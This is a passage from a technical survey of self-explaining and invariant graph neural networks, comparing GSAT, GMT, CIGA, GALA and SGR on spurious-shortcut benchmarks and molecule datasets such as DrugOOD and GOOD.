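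With GIN, GSAT is clearly more accurate than ordinary training and DIR. Miao and colleagues also ran GSAT with the GNN that Wu and colleagues had used for DIR. At $b = 0.9$, GSAT then reached an accuracy of 53.11% and a Precision@5 of 0.416, compared with 39.87% and 0.192 for DIR.

PNA with ordinary training and no protection against shortcuts reaches 61.40% accuracy at $b = 0.9$, far higher than GSAT with GIN, and adding GSAT to PNA lowers it. The type of GNN therefore matters more here than the limit on information. Starting from a pre-trained GIN makes GSAT's explanations much better but its predictions worse.

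To find out what each part of GSAT contributes, Miao and colleagues removed the penalty, the randomness, or both. These are the results with GIN, in the same format:

| Version | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 49.12 / 74.07 | 44.22 / 71.97 |
| No penalty | 49.67 / 65.92 | 49.84 / 66.31 |
| No randomness | 41.90 / 55.78 | 37.98 / 55.27 |
| Neither | 45.88 / 60.61 | 42.25 / 66.19 |

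The penalty improves the explanations, but it improves accuracy only at $b = 0.5$, where removing it lowers accuracy from 51.86% to 45.97%. At $b = 0.9$, accuracy is higher without it, although the scores vary by more than five points between runs. In the theorem, shortcuts are removed because of the limit on information, which the penalty enforces. At high bias, however, the gain in accuracy seems to come largely from training on randomly thinned graphs. With PNA, the penalty raised average accuracy at every level of bias, so this explanation may not hold for other GNNs.

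On real molecules, the gains in accuracy are small. For Molhiv, GSAT left GIN's AUC almost unchanged (76.69 before, 76.47 after) and raised PNA's from 78.91 to 80.24. It also raised PNA's average on four of five other molecule datasets. The largest increase was on BACE, where the average rose from 73.52 to 77.41 and results vary by two to three points between runs.

On Mutag, the version of MUTAG used in these experiments, GSAT's explanation AUC was 99.60, compared with 91.04 for the best competing method. The test covers only mutagenic molecules that contain NO₂ or NH₂ and counts those groups as the correct explanation, so it measures plausibility. Miao and colleagues also use this dataset to show why they distrust post-hoc explainers. Two of these, PGExplainer and GraphMask, found good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, but the explanations got worse as further training lowered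 the loss. A user who did not already know the correct explanations could not tell when to stop training.

### Soft weights and sampled subgraphs

GSAT describes its rationale as a random subgraph, but after training its classifier reads a single graph with weighted edges. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that this changes what the model computes. If $f(G_S)$ is the classifier's prediction for a subgraph and $p_e$ the probability of keeping edge $e$, the average prediction over all subgraphs is

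$$F(p; G) = \sum_{G_S \subseteq G} f(G_S) \prod_{e \in G_S} p_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1 - p_e)$$

This sum is called the subgraph multilinear extension (SubMT). A graph with 35 edges has more than 34 billion subgraphs, so GSAT and similar models don't compute the sum directly. Instead, they multiply each message by $p_e$ and run the classifier once.

The two results can differ even in a GNN without non-linear functions. In two layers, information can travel from a node to its neighbour and back along the same edge, so the weight $e$ of that edge appears in the output as $e^2$. Let the probability of keeping the edge be 0.5. In a sampled subgraph, $e$ is either 0 or 1, and $e^2$ equals $e$:

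$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = 0.5 \cdot 1^2 + 0.5 \cdot 0^2 = 0.5$$

With a soft weight, the same term is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The two values are equal for edges that are certain to be kept or dropped, but at GSAT's base rate they are 0.7 and 0.49. The classifier therefore misrepresents mostly the edges outside the rationale.

The proof by Chen and colleagues treats every term as a power of one edge's weight, which overstates the problem for linear GNNs. Many terms are products of different edges' weights. For two independent edges with weights of 0.5, averaging over sampled edges and using the soft weights directly both give $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$. Non-linear functions create further gaps, however. For example, $\max(0, e_1 + e_2 - 1)$ detects whether two edges are both present. Its average over sampled edges is 0.25, but it gives 0 when both soft weights are 0.5.

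The random weights during training do not fully solve this, because Gumbel-softmax produces fractions. With GSAT's settings and a keeping probability of 0.5, the weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of $e^2$ is 1/3, still below 0.5.

### GMT and counterfactual fidelity

Chen and colleagues propose the Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), which has two versions. GMT-lin uses the edge weights in one round of message passing and the original edges in all others. Each weight then enters a linear GNN's output only once, which removes terms such as $e^2$. But the other rounds also carry messages along edges outside the rationale.

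GMT-sam draws many random subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. Training this way takes longer, about six hours on MNIST-75sp. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues freeze the extractor and train a new classifier on its output without the repeated sampling. The finished model therefore approximates the sampled average instead of computing it each time.

To measure the consequences for explanations, they define counterfactual fidelity. Whenever two graphs have true label probabilities that differ by at least $\delta$, a model with fidelity $\epsilon$ must give predictions that differ by at least $\epsilon\delta$. Nobody can check all such pairs, so they estimate it as follows:

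1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the extractor's edge scores before the sigmoid function.
2. Draw random scores from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and convert them to weights between 0 and 1.
3. Run the classifier with the random weights and measure how far its prediction moves.
4. Repeat this several times and average the distances.

If the learned weights matter, replacing them should change the prediction. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT scored two to three times lower than GMT-sam with 10 or 100 samples, which is reasonable evidence that GSAT's predictions depend less on its learned weights. But the estimate does not test whether the true label would change, as the definition requires, so a model whose predictions change too much under any disturbance also scores well. Because it randomizes all edges together, the estimate also cannot show whether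 the prediction depends on the rationale or on the rest of the graph.

The improvements on Spurious-Motif are easier to interpret. The table gives accuracy and explanation AUC with GIN, including new runs of GSAT:

| Model | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.45 / 74.49 | 43.57 / 72.95 | 45.39 / 65.25 |
| GMT-lin | 47.69 / 76.06 | 53.11 / 76.50 | 46.22 / 80.57 |
| GMT-sam | 60.09 / 85.50 | 54.34 / 84.67 | 55.83 / 73.49 |

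With PNA at $b = 0.9$, GSAT reached 51.51%, below the 61.40% from ordinary training, while GMT-sam reached 67.90%. On Molhiv, the differences from GSAT were only about one point.

Much of GMT-sam's accuracy comes from the new classifier. With the original classifier, GMT-sam's accuracy at $b = 0.5$ was 46.85%, about the same as GSAT's. Training a new classifier on GSAT's extractor hardly helped, giving 46.54% at $b = 0.5$ and 47.76% at $b = 0.9$. The most plausible explanation is that sampling produces a better extractor, but a new classifier is needed to benefit from it.

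### What remains of the case for GSAT

The criticism concerns how GSAT implements the bottleneck. GMT keeps the bottleneck itself and uses the same penalty. Chen and colleagues also accept GSAT's main restriction and limit their analysis to FIIF shortcuts.

GSAT's defenders can also question whether the average prediction over subgraphs is the right standard for training. GSAT's formula averages the loss over random subgraphs, whereas Chen and colleagues average the predictions first and then calculate the loss. One properly sampled subgraph per training step gives an unbiased estimate of GSAT's average loss. Chen and colleagues' objection still applies to the fractional weights used in training and the soft weights used afterwards.

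Part of the gap in explanation quality may also come from Chen and colleagues' new runs of GSAT. At $b = 0.9$ with GIN, they obtained an AUC of 65.25 for GSAT, whereas Miao and colleagues had reported 71.97, close to GMT-sam's 73.49. With PNA, GSAT's original score of 88.66 is higher than GMT-sam's 85.26. The two groups used slightly different penalties, because GSAT's released code departs from the published formula, which Chen and colleagues followed. Chen and colleagues found that both forms work about equally well, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The difference in accuracy is more robust, since GMT-sam also beats GSAT's original accuracy with both GNNs at all three levels of bias.

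Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, also could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on all datasets with their own GNNs. Their alternative, which has no extractor, restricts the GNN's operations so that each prediction is an exact sum of contributions from the node features. On synthetic and chemical benchmarks, they report that these contributions match the known rationale better than GSAT's scores do, with a small loss in accuracy.

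GSAT's explanations can also improve without further training. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a trained GSAT to a graph, weight the edges by the resulting scores, and run the extractor again on the weighted graph. They multiply the old scores by the new ones, so an edge's score can't increase. With GIN at $b = 0.9$, this raised the explanation AUC from 71.97 to 80.49, while accuracy stayed at about 44%.

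In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason a second pass can help. When they ran GSAT and three other self-explaining GNNs on the models' own explanations for BA-2Motifs, the motif edges kept nearly the same scores, but the scores of some irrelevant edges changed. They suggest that an irrelevant edge can get a high score because of the messages around it, and that the score changes when those messages do. Lowering the scores of unstable edges improved the explanations.

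Explanations can also change when only the random seed for training changes. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to weak limits on explanation size, which allow redundant edges. GSAT's base rate of 0.7 is one such weak limit, but Miao and colleagues found that rates close to 0 often made the explanations worse or less stable. Tai, Zhong and colleagues recommend combining the explanations of several trained models, since redundancy is difficult to remove from any single one.

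## Two-piece graphs: when the data cannot tell cause from shortcut

Neither DIR's theorem nor GSAT's covers PIIF shortcuts, such as the chloride ion, which depend on the label. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning), a method for both FIIF and PIIF shortcuts. A year later, Chen and colleagues showed that CIGA fails when the shortcut predicts the label better than the cause does. They also proved that, without environment labels or further assumptions, no method can find the cause in every dataset. The proof uses graphs made of only two pieces, so we can work through it by hand.

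### CIGA and what graphs of one class share

CIGA looks for the rationale $\hat{G}_c$ that says most about the label $Y$ while being independent of the environment $E$. Since $E$ is unknown, CIGA replaces the independence condition with one about pairs of graphs. Two graphs labeled "house" may come from different environments and have different backgrounds, but both contain a house. The part that graphs of one class have most in common should therefore be the cause:

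$$\max\; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c| \le s_c} I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

Here $\tilde{G}_c$ is the rationale of another training graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is the size of the causal subgraph. Taken literally, the second mutual information is zero for every rationale, because two graphs drawn independently from one class share no information once we know the class. In training, CIGA uses a contrastive score instead:

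$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})}}{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})} + \sum_i e^{\phi(h, h_i)}}$$

The vectors $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ represent the rationales of two graphs with the same label, the vectors $h_i$ represent rationales from other classes, and $\phi$ measures similarity. The score is high when rationales are similar within a class and different between classes.

The size $s_c$ is usually unknown, and without a limit the whole graph would be a solution. A second version, CIGAv2, drops the limit. Its objective also increases with how well the remainder predicts the label, as long as the remainder does not predict it better than the rationale does. If the extractor adds part of the base to the rationale, the remainder loses information about the label and the objective falls.

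Chen and colleagues prove that both versions find the cause under several conditions. The process that assembles the graphs must be invertible, each environment must supply the same number of graphs, and for the first version all causal subgraphs must have the same known size. They also assume that

$$H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, the causal part varies no more within a class than the spurious part does. Spurious-Motif meets this condition, since every graph labeled "house" contains the same motif but the bases differ.

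The table shows test accuracy in percent on their version of Spurious-Motif. CNC is a method that uses a contrastive loss but no extractor.

| Model | Balanced | $b = 0.6$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.49 | 55.48 | 49.64 |
| DIR | 58.73 | 48.72 | 41.90 |
| CNC | 70.44 | 66.79 | 50.25 |
| CIGA, first version | 71.07 | 63.23 | 51.78 |
| CIGAv2 | 77.33 | 69.29 | 63.41 |

CIGAv2 beats ordinary training by about 14 points at $b = 0.9$, but by about 18 points in the balanced version, which has no shortcut. So, as with DIR, much of the gain may have little to do with avoiding the shortcut. CIGAv1 gains only two points at $b = 0.9$, which is less than the variation between runs.

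DIR does worse here than ordinary training, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues argue that DIR has no guarantee for either kind of shortcut. Their argument is consistent with DIR's theorem, which assumes the correct split into cause and background is known.

### Building a two-piece graph

Each two-piece graph has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of a motif and a base. Suppose the motif is a house or a cycle and the base is a grid or a hexagon. The house and the grid go with the label +1, and the cycle and the hexagon go with −1. In environment $e$, the generator chooses the two pieces by

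$$C = Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\alpha), \qquad S = Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e)$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}(p)$ is −1 with probability $p$ and +1 otherwise. The motif therefore matches the label with probability $1 - \alpha$ and the base with probability $1 - \beta_e$. The number $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, while $\beta_e$ can change, so we can describe an environment by the pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$.

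The motif and the base depend on the label in the same way. Under the definition, the motif counts as the cause only because its relation to the label is stable.

Suppose the motif matches the label in 75% of graphs and the base matches it in 85%. If we see a house motif, the probability of the label +1 is 75%. If we also see a grid base, it rises to 94%, and if we see a hexagon base instead, it falls to 35%. The base adds information about the label even when we know the motif, so DIR's independence condition, $Y \perp S \mid C$, fails.

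CIGA's condition also fails, because $H(C \mid Y)$ is 0.81 bits and $H(S \mid Y)$ is 0.61. Two graphs with the same label share a motif in 62.5% of cases and a base in 74.5%. For graphs with different labels, the figures are 37.5% and 25.5%. The base matches more often than the motif within a class and less often between classes, so the contrastive score favors the shortcut.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath and colleagues, introduced this setup by reducing the dataset of coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Its first example has the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which together give the 75% and 85% used above. A model trained in the ordinary way on these environments learns to follow the colour. In a later environment where the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, that model is wrong 90% of the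 time, compared with 25% for a model that follows the digit.

### Swapping after a reversed split

Suppose a dataset has 200 graphs, 100 with each label. Of the graphs labeled +1, 75 contain a house and 25 a cycle, while 85 have a grid as their base and 15 a hexagon. For the graphs labeled −1, the counts in each pair are reversed. Now suppose the extractor mistakenly selects the base as the rationale.

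DIR and GREA then pair each base with the motifs of other graphs and keep the label of the graph the base came from. The 200 graphs contain 100 houses and 100 cycles, so each base is paired with both motifs equally often. In the swapped data, the motif matches the label in 50% of cases, while the base still matches it in 85%. The swap changes the environment from (0.25, 0.15) to (0.5, 0.15), where the cause contains no information about the label.

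If the extractor had selected the motif, the same procedure would have left the motif at 75% and lowered the base to 50%. Swapping destroys the information in whichever piece the extractor leaves out, so it can reinforce the extractor's choice whether or not that choice is correct.

Minimizing DIR's loss does not correct the mistake either. If the classifier learns to ignore the swapped-in piece, its lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.42 with the base as the rationale and 0.56 with the motif. In both cases the loss is the same for every swap, so DIR's variance penalty is zero. DIR's objective is therefore lower for the shortcut, whatever the penalty's weight.

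The calculation assumes a completely reversed split, but a real extractor may select parts of both pieces. Chen and colleagues expect partial errors to strengthen the shortcut too, because any part of the base that remains in the rationale stays paired with its label in the swapped graphs.

### Two origins for the same data

Other methods, such as MoleOOD and GIL (both from 2022), infer environment labels for the training graphs instead of creating new environments. They then look for a rationale that works in all the inferred environments. This can fail even when the true environments differ clearly.

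In this example, the motif matches the label in 80% of graphs in each of two environments. The base matches it in 90% of graphs in one environment and 70% in the other. The table gives the percentage of graphs with each combination, and the last column pools equal numbers of graphs from both environments.

| Matches the label | Base at 90% | Base at 70% | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif and base | 72 | 56 | 64 |
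| Motif only | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Base only | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Neither | 2 | 6 | 4 |

With environment labels, we can see that only the motif is stable. But in the pooled data, each piece matches the label in 80% of graphs, and the table looks the same if we swap the two.

Now suppose the base matches the label in 80% of graphs in both environments, while the motif matches it in 90% of graphs in one environment and 70% in the other. The base is now the cause, but the pooled data are the same as before. Any method that receives only the pooled graphs must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, even with more graphs or a larger GNN.

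The result applies to a method that uses only the pooled data. A chemist who knows that nitro groups can damage DNA has a reason from outside those data to prefer one piece over the other.

### What environment labels can and cannot do

Environment labels make the two cases distinguishable in principle, but IRM may still fail to tell them apart. The version used in practice replaces IRM's constraint with a penalty that only tests whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would lower the error in some environment, and a model can pass this test while using the shortcut.

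Kamath and colleagues show this with the training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where the cause is the stronger signal. The table gives the squared loss of three predictors, including in a test environment where the shortcut is mostly reversed.

| Environment | Ordinary training | IRM, exact constraint | IRM, practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2), training | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
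| (0.1, 0.25), training | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| (0.1, 0.9), test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM generalizes worse than ordinary training, even with infinitely many training environments. In this example, all three predictors choose the same label for every input, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) revisits this failure and combines IRM with V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the loss across environments. This could help because, in the figures above, the exact version has the same loss in both training environments, whereas the practical version has losses of 0.15 and 0.17.

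*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) criticizes IRM more generally. It assumes that the label determines the means of two sets of features, one stable and one that varies with the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the stable ones only when there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only the varying features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the correct one.

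For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's penalty and behaves almost perfectly on the training environments, but acts like an ordinarily trained model when the test environment is different enough. If the shortcut is reversed in the test environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The result also covers related objectives, including a penalty on the variance of the loss. It shows that these objectives allow such a predictor, but not that training will find it.

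### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that they consider the minimum for finding the cause without environment labels. They call the first variation sufficiency. For every spurious subgraph $G_s$, there must be two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while that of the causal subgraph $G_c$ stays the same:

$$P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_s) \neq P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_s), \qquad P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_c) = P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_c)$$

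If the base matched the label in exactly 85% of graphs in every training environment, its correlation with the label would be as stable as the motif's, and a method could not identify the base as spurious even with perfect environment labels.

The other assumption, variation consistency, is that the same piece has the stronger link with the label in every training environment. Chen and colleagues write it as

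$$H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y) \quad \text{for every training environment}$$

but the formula demands less than the words. In the example with the base at 90% and 70% and the motif at 80%, the two entropies differ in both environments, so the formula holds. The order of the two pieces reverses, however, and this is the case that the assumption is meant to exclude. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for molecules, because the way people collect data is unlikely to reverse which of a functional group and a molecule's scaffold (its core structure) is more strongly linked to the label.

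Pooled data cannot confirm either assumption, because both concern differences between environments. Two equally strong pieces would be a warning sign, but unequal averages do not prove that the same piece is stronger in every environment. For example, a base that matches in 95% of graphs in one environment and 65% in another averages 80%. This is higher than the average for a motif that matches in 75% of graphs in both, although the motif is stronger in the second environment.

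If we had environment labels, we could check how each candidate piece relates to the target label in each environment. We would then see which piece's relationship varies, and would no longer need a method that works without environment labels. We still could not detect a shortcut that stays stable during training and breaks later.

The two assumptions are also not enough by themselves, as we can see by returning to data in which the motif matches the label in 75% of graphs and the base in 85%. These data can arise in two ways:

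| | Motif | Base | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base varies | 75% in both environments | 90% and 80% | motif |
| Motif varies | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | base |

In both rows, the base is the stronger piece in every environment and only one piece varies, so both assumptions hold. The pooled data are also identical. Choosing between the rows therefore requires either more information or an assumption about whether the stronger piece is the cause or the shortcut. CIGA assumes that it is the cause.

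### Seven methods on two-piece graphs

Chen and colleagues built three-class datasets with the motifs of Spurious-Motif, each with 9,000 training graphs. The strength of each piece is a number from 0.6 to 0.9. At a strength of 0.7, a piece takes the form that goes with the label in 70% of graphs and takes one of the three forms at random in the other 30%, so it matches the label in about 80% of graphs overall.

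The column headings below give the resulting percentages for the cause and the shortcut in training, and the cells give accuracy in percent. The bases in the test graphs are unbiased, so a model that used only the shortcut should score about 33%. The oracle is a GNN trained on data without the distribution shift.

| Method | Cause 87, shortcut 73 | Cause 87, shortcut 80 | Cause 87, shortcut 93 | Cause 80, shortcut 93 |
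|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.33 | 75.65 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| Ordinary training with an extractor | 83.84 | 83.05 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
| GREA | 82.86 | 82.72 | 50.34 | 39.01 |
| GSAT | 80.54 | 78.11 | 48.63 | 36.62 |
| MoleOOD | 49.93 | 49.85 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
| GIL | 83.51 | 82.67 | 51.76 | 40.07 |
| DisC | 60.47 | 54.29 | 45.06 | 39.42 |
| CIGA | 84.03 | 83.21 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| Oracle | 84.73 | 85.42 | 84.28 | 78.38 |

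When the cause is stronger than the shortcut, GREA, GIL and CIGA come close to the oracle. A self-explaining GNN with ordinary training does too, so these datasets hardly need an invariant method. When the shortcut is stronger, every method falls far below the oracle. In the hardest setting, CIGA is less than a point better than ordinary training, and the other methods are worse.

GREA's results fit the calculation for reversed splits, although accuracy alone does not show which piece its extractor selected. MoleOOD's results are harder to explain, because it trails ordinary training by 27 points even in the easiest setting. Chen and colleagues suggest that it inferred poor environment labels. An unsuitable design could also be responsible, as could poor tuning, since they did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

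DisC makes the opposite assumption to CIGA and treats the piece that a model learns most easily as the shortcut. Its loss gives extra weight to graphs the model already predicts confidently, which makes the model rely even more on the easiest clue. DisC then tries to learn the cause from the rest of the graph. It does not do well when the shortcut is stronger, even though its assumption should help there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DisC discarding too much of what it has learned. Its accuracy also varies by 8 to 18 points between runs.

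### GALA learns from an assistant's mistakes

To handle a stronger shortcut, Chen and colleagues extended CIGA with an assistant model and called the result GALA (Graph Invariant Learning Assistant). The assistant can be an ordinary GNN. It is useful because it relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes identify the graphs where the shortcut fails.

Take 1,000 graphs in which the motif matches the label 75% of the time and the base 85%. An assistant that follows the base is right on 850 graphs and wrong on 150:

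| | Assistant right (850 graphs) | Assistant wrong (150 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Motif matches the label | 75% | 75% |
| Base matches the label | 100% | 0% |

Only the motif has the same relation to the label in both groups. GALA therefore requires rationales to be alike across the two groups within each class:

$$\max\; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max\; I(\hat{G}_c^{\,p}; \hat{G}_c^{\,n} \mid Y)$$

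The superscript $p$ marks rationales from graphs the assistant classified correctly, and $n$ marks those from graphs it got wrong. Training proceeds in these steps:

1. Train the assistant and record its prediction for every graph.
2. For each graph, find others with the same label but a different prediction, and train the extractor and classifier to make their rationales more alike.
3. Find graphs with a different label but the same prediction, and train the model to make their rationales less alike.

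Suppose two graphs are labeled +1, one with a grid as its base and the other with a hexagon. The assistant predicts different labels for them, and GALA pulls their rationales together. Because the bases differ, the extractor can make the rationales alike only by selecting the motif, which is a house in most graphs labeled +1. A graph labeled −1 with a grid gets the same prediction as the +1 graph with a grid, and GALA pushes their rationales apart, which would be impossible if the extractor selected the grid in both.

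GALA needs an assistant model that makes enough mistakes. In the hardest setting, the shortcut fails in only about 600 of the 9,000 training graphs, and if the assistant memorized them, GALA would have nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues balance the two groups by repeating graphs from the smaller one. They also tried sorting graphs by clusters in the assistant's internal vectors instead of by its predictions, which worked better when the assistant had learned the shortcut well.

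GALA scored 76.42% and 72.50% in the two settings with a stronger shortcut, compared with 57.87% and 43.62% for CIGA. In the hardest setting the oracle reached 78.38%, and a perfect rule based on the cause alone would score about 80%. GALA therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the other methods lost.

The pattern was similar on a graph version of the coloured digits. During training, the digit matches the label in 75% of images and the colour in 85%, but in the test data the colour matches in only 10%. GALA's accuracy was 68.94%, slightly above the oracle's 67.76%. Ordinary training reached 21.56% and CIGA 15.83%, so both mostly followed the colour. DisC's 50.26% is no better than guessing, because there are only two classes. CIGAv2, which this comparison left out, scored 44.91% in the 2022 paper, which is below chance.

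### If the assistant learns the cause first

Now suppose the motif matches the label in 85% of graphs and the base matches it in 75%. If the assistant predicts from the motif, the motif matches the label in every graph the assistant gets right and in none that it gets wrong, while the base matches in 75% of each group. GALA's comparison would therefore favor the base, which is the shortcut.

Using both pieces does not help the model. When the pieces point to different labels, the best prediction follows the stronger one, so the model would still make the same mistakes as if it used only the motif.

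Chen and colleagues expect GALA to work in this case too. They argue that the assistant will learn both correlations, but that the true cause will still maximize GALA's objective. But they assume that the cause has the same relation to the label in both groups. That assumption fails if the assistant's predictions, and therefore the groups, depend on the cause.

GALA nevertheless did well in the experiments where the cause was stronger, scoring 84.27% and 83.65%. One likely reason is that the classification loss already favored the cause. The same type of self-explaining GNN scored 83.84% and 83.05% without GALA's comparison, so GALA had little left to improve.

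Another possible reason is that Chen and colleagues selected models on a validation set where the shortcut was weaker than in the training data, so a model that relied on it would usually lose accuracy. The validation set acted as a second environment and supplied information that the impossibility proof assumes is missing. All methods had this information, so the comparison between them is still fair. The validation set cannot explain GALA's lead in the hardest setting, because the cause and the shortcut were equally strong there and a rule based on either would have scored about the same.

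The order in which the assistant learns the two pieces also depends on more than how strongly each is correlated with the label. In Spurious-Motif, for example, a GNN may learn the base first even though the motif predicts the label better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of the two pieces can influence what a model learns, and leave this for future work.

*Learning from shortcut* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGR (Shortcut-guided Graph Rationalization), which is based on the idea that models learn shortcuts first. SGR trains a GNN, called the shortcut guider, for two to four epochs (passes through the training data) and then freezes it. A second model divides each graph into a rationale and a remainder. Minimizing its loss lowers the mutual information between the rationale and the guider's vector for the graph, and raises it between the remainder and that vector.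 SGR also combines rationales with the remainders of other graphs, much as GREA does.

To test whether shortcuts come first, Yue and colleagues added 1,000 graphs with a cycle on a tree to 3,000 balanced graphs. After two epochs, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but still high on the balanced ones. The GNN had therefore learned the common combination early, but it may not have used only the tree. About a third of the trees in this dataset come with a house or a crane, so a well-calibrated prediction from the tree alone would leave a loss of about 0.41 on the added graphs. The actual loss was much lower, so either the GNN was overconfident about trees or it had also learned something about the cycles.

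SGR reached 58.01% accuracy on this dataset, compared with 37.36% for ordinary training and 48.82% for DisC, all with the same type of GNN. SGR's accuracy varied by more than 12 points between runs. On the usual Spurious-Motif data at $b = 0.9$, SGR scored 46.58%, slightly below GSAT's 47.32%.

SGR uses the timing of training and GALA uses the assistant's mistakes, but both depend on the same guess about what a model learns first. Yue and colleagues trained guiders for one to ten epochs on MolBACE, a dataset of real molecules. SGR's performance improved up to the third epoch and then declined. They conclude that the guider moves from shortcuts to the real rationale as training continues. The decline fits this explanation, but nobody has identified the shortcuts in MolBACE, so we cannot confirm from this experiment what the guider learned at each stage.

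Yue and colleagues acknowledge that SGR can treat the real rationale as a shortcut if the dataset has no serious shortcut problem. They recommend first training a plain self-explaining GNN and testing it on data from a different distribution, then using SGR only if accuracy drops sharply. This check requires labeled graphs from a second environment, which researchers can also use to test directly whether the relation between a suspected shortcut and the label has changed.

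## Drug-activity benchmarks: do invariant methods beat ordinary training?

Nobody knows which shortcuts a collection of real drug molecules contains, so researchers cannot insert and measure them as they do in the two-piece graphs. Instead, they train on one kind of molecule, test on another, and compare how much accuracy each method keeps. Most invariant methods do about as well as ordinary training on these benchmarks. The newest ones do better, usually by a few points, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding shortcuts.

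### How the benchmarks split molecules

*DrugOOD* (2022) describes a program that builds such datasets from ChEMBL, a large public database of measurements of how molecules act on biological targets. It includes 96 ready-made datasets, which differ in how they split the molecules, what they measure and how noisy their labels are. The six that matter here cover two measurements, EC50 and Ki, each split by assay, by scaffold and by size. EC50 is the concentration at which a compound reaches half its maximum effect, and Ki describes how tightly an inhibitor binds. Each molecule is labeled active or inactive. The task is "ligand-based", meaning the GNN receives the molecule but not the protein.

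An assay is a single experimental test with its own protocol. In the assay split, the training and test molecules come from different assays. A model loses accuracy on this split if it learned patterns specific to particular laboratories, such as a preference for one chemical family. But two assays may also involve different proteins, and a functional group that helps a molecule bind to one protein may not help it bind to another. The relation between the group and the label then changes too, so no subgraph causes the label in every environment.

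A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the chains that connect them, without the side chains. For example, the scaffold of nitrobenzene is the benzene ring. In the scaffold split, the test molecules have scaffolds that do not occur in training, so remembering which chemical families were active does not help a model. In *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, Zeng and Gan (2025) treat functional groups as the stable part of a molecule and scaffolds as irrelevant to its properties. This assumption can be wrong. For example, the hypothesis about ADRB2 that McCloskey and colleagues tested requires a benzene ring, which is part of the scaffold.

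The size split separates molecules by number of atoms. It penalizes models that predict activity from size, a shortcut that affinity models may also use. However, the GNNs in the DrugOOD experiments sum all node vectors before predicting, so the sum changes with size even if the GNN has learned only the right functional groups.

A fall in accuracy on any of these splits shows that something the model learned does not carry over. It doesn't tell us whether a shortcut stopped working or whether the test molecules were simply unfamiliar. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark with six datasets for whole graphs and five for single nodes, tries to separate these two cases. The joint probability of graph $X$ and label $Y$ is

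$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$$

A covariate shift changes $P(X)$ and leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ the same, while a concept shift does the reverse. For a given property, such as size, GOOD provides a covariate-shift split, a concept-shift split and a split with no shift.

GOOD-Motif illustrates the difference between covariate and concept shift. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes its two covariate splits. In one, the bases are wheels, trees and ladders in training, stars in validation and paths in the test. A GNN that has learned to predict "house" from a tree gets no misleading clue from a path, because its training graphs contained none. In the other, training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and test graphs have 68 to 155. These splits mainly test whether a model can handle a new background. The concept shift is closer to the problem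 of shortcuts, because familiar backgrounds appear with different labels than in training.

When GOOD-HIV's molecules were split by size, DIR did well compared with other methods under concept shift but failed under covariate shift. This fits its design, because DIR can only swap in backgrounds from the training data. Zeng and Gan argue that invariant learning in general has the same limitation.

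The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in real molecules. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that a pure shift of either kind requires synthetic graphs or synthetic features added to real ones. If we sort real molecules by size, both their functional groups and the link between those groups and the label may change.

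### The 2023 comparison

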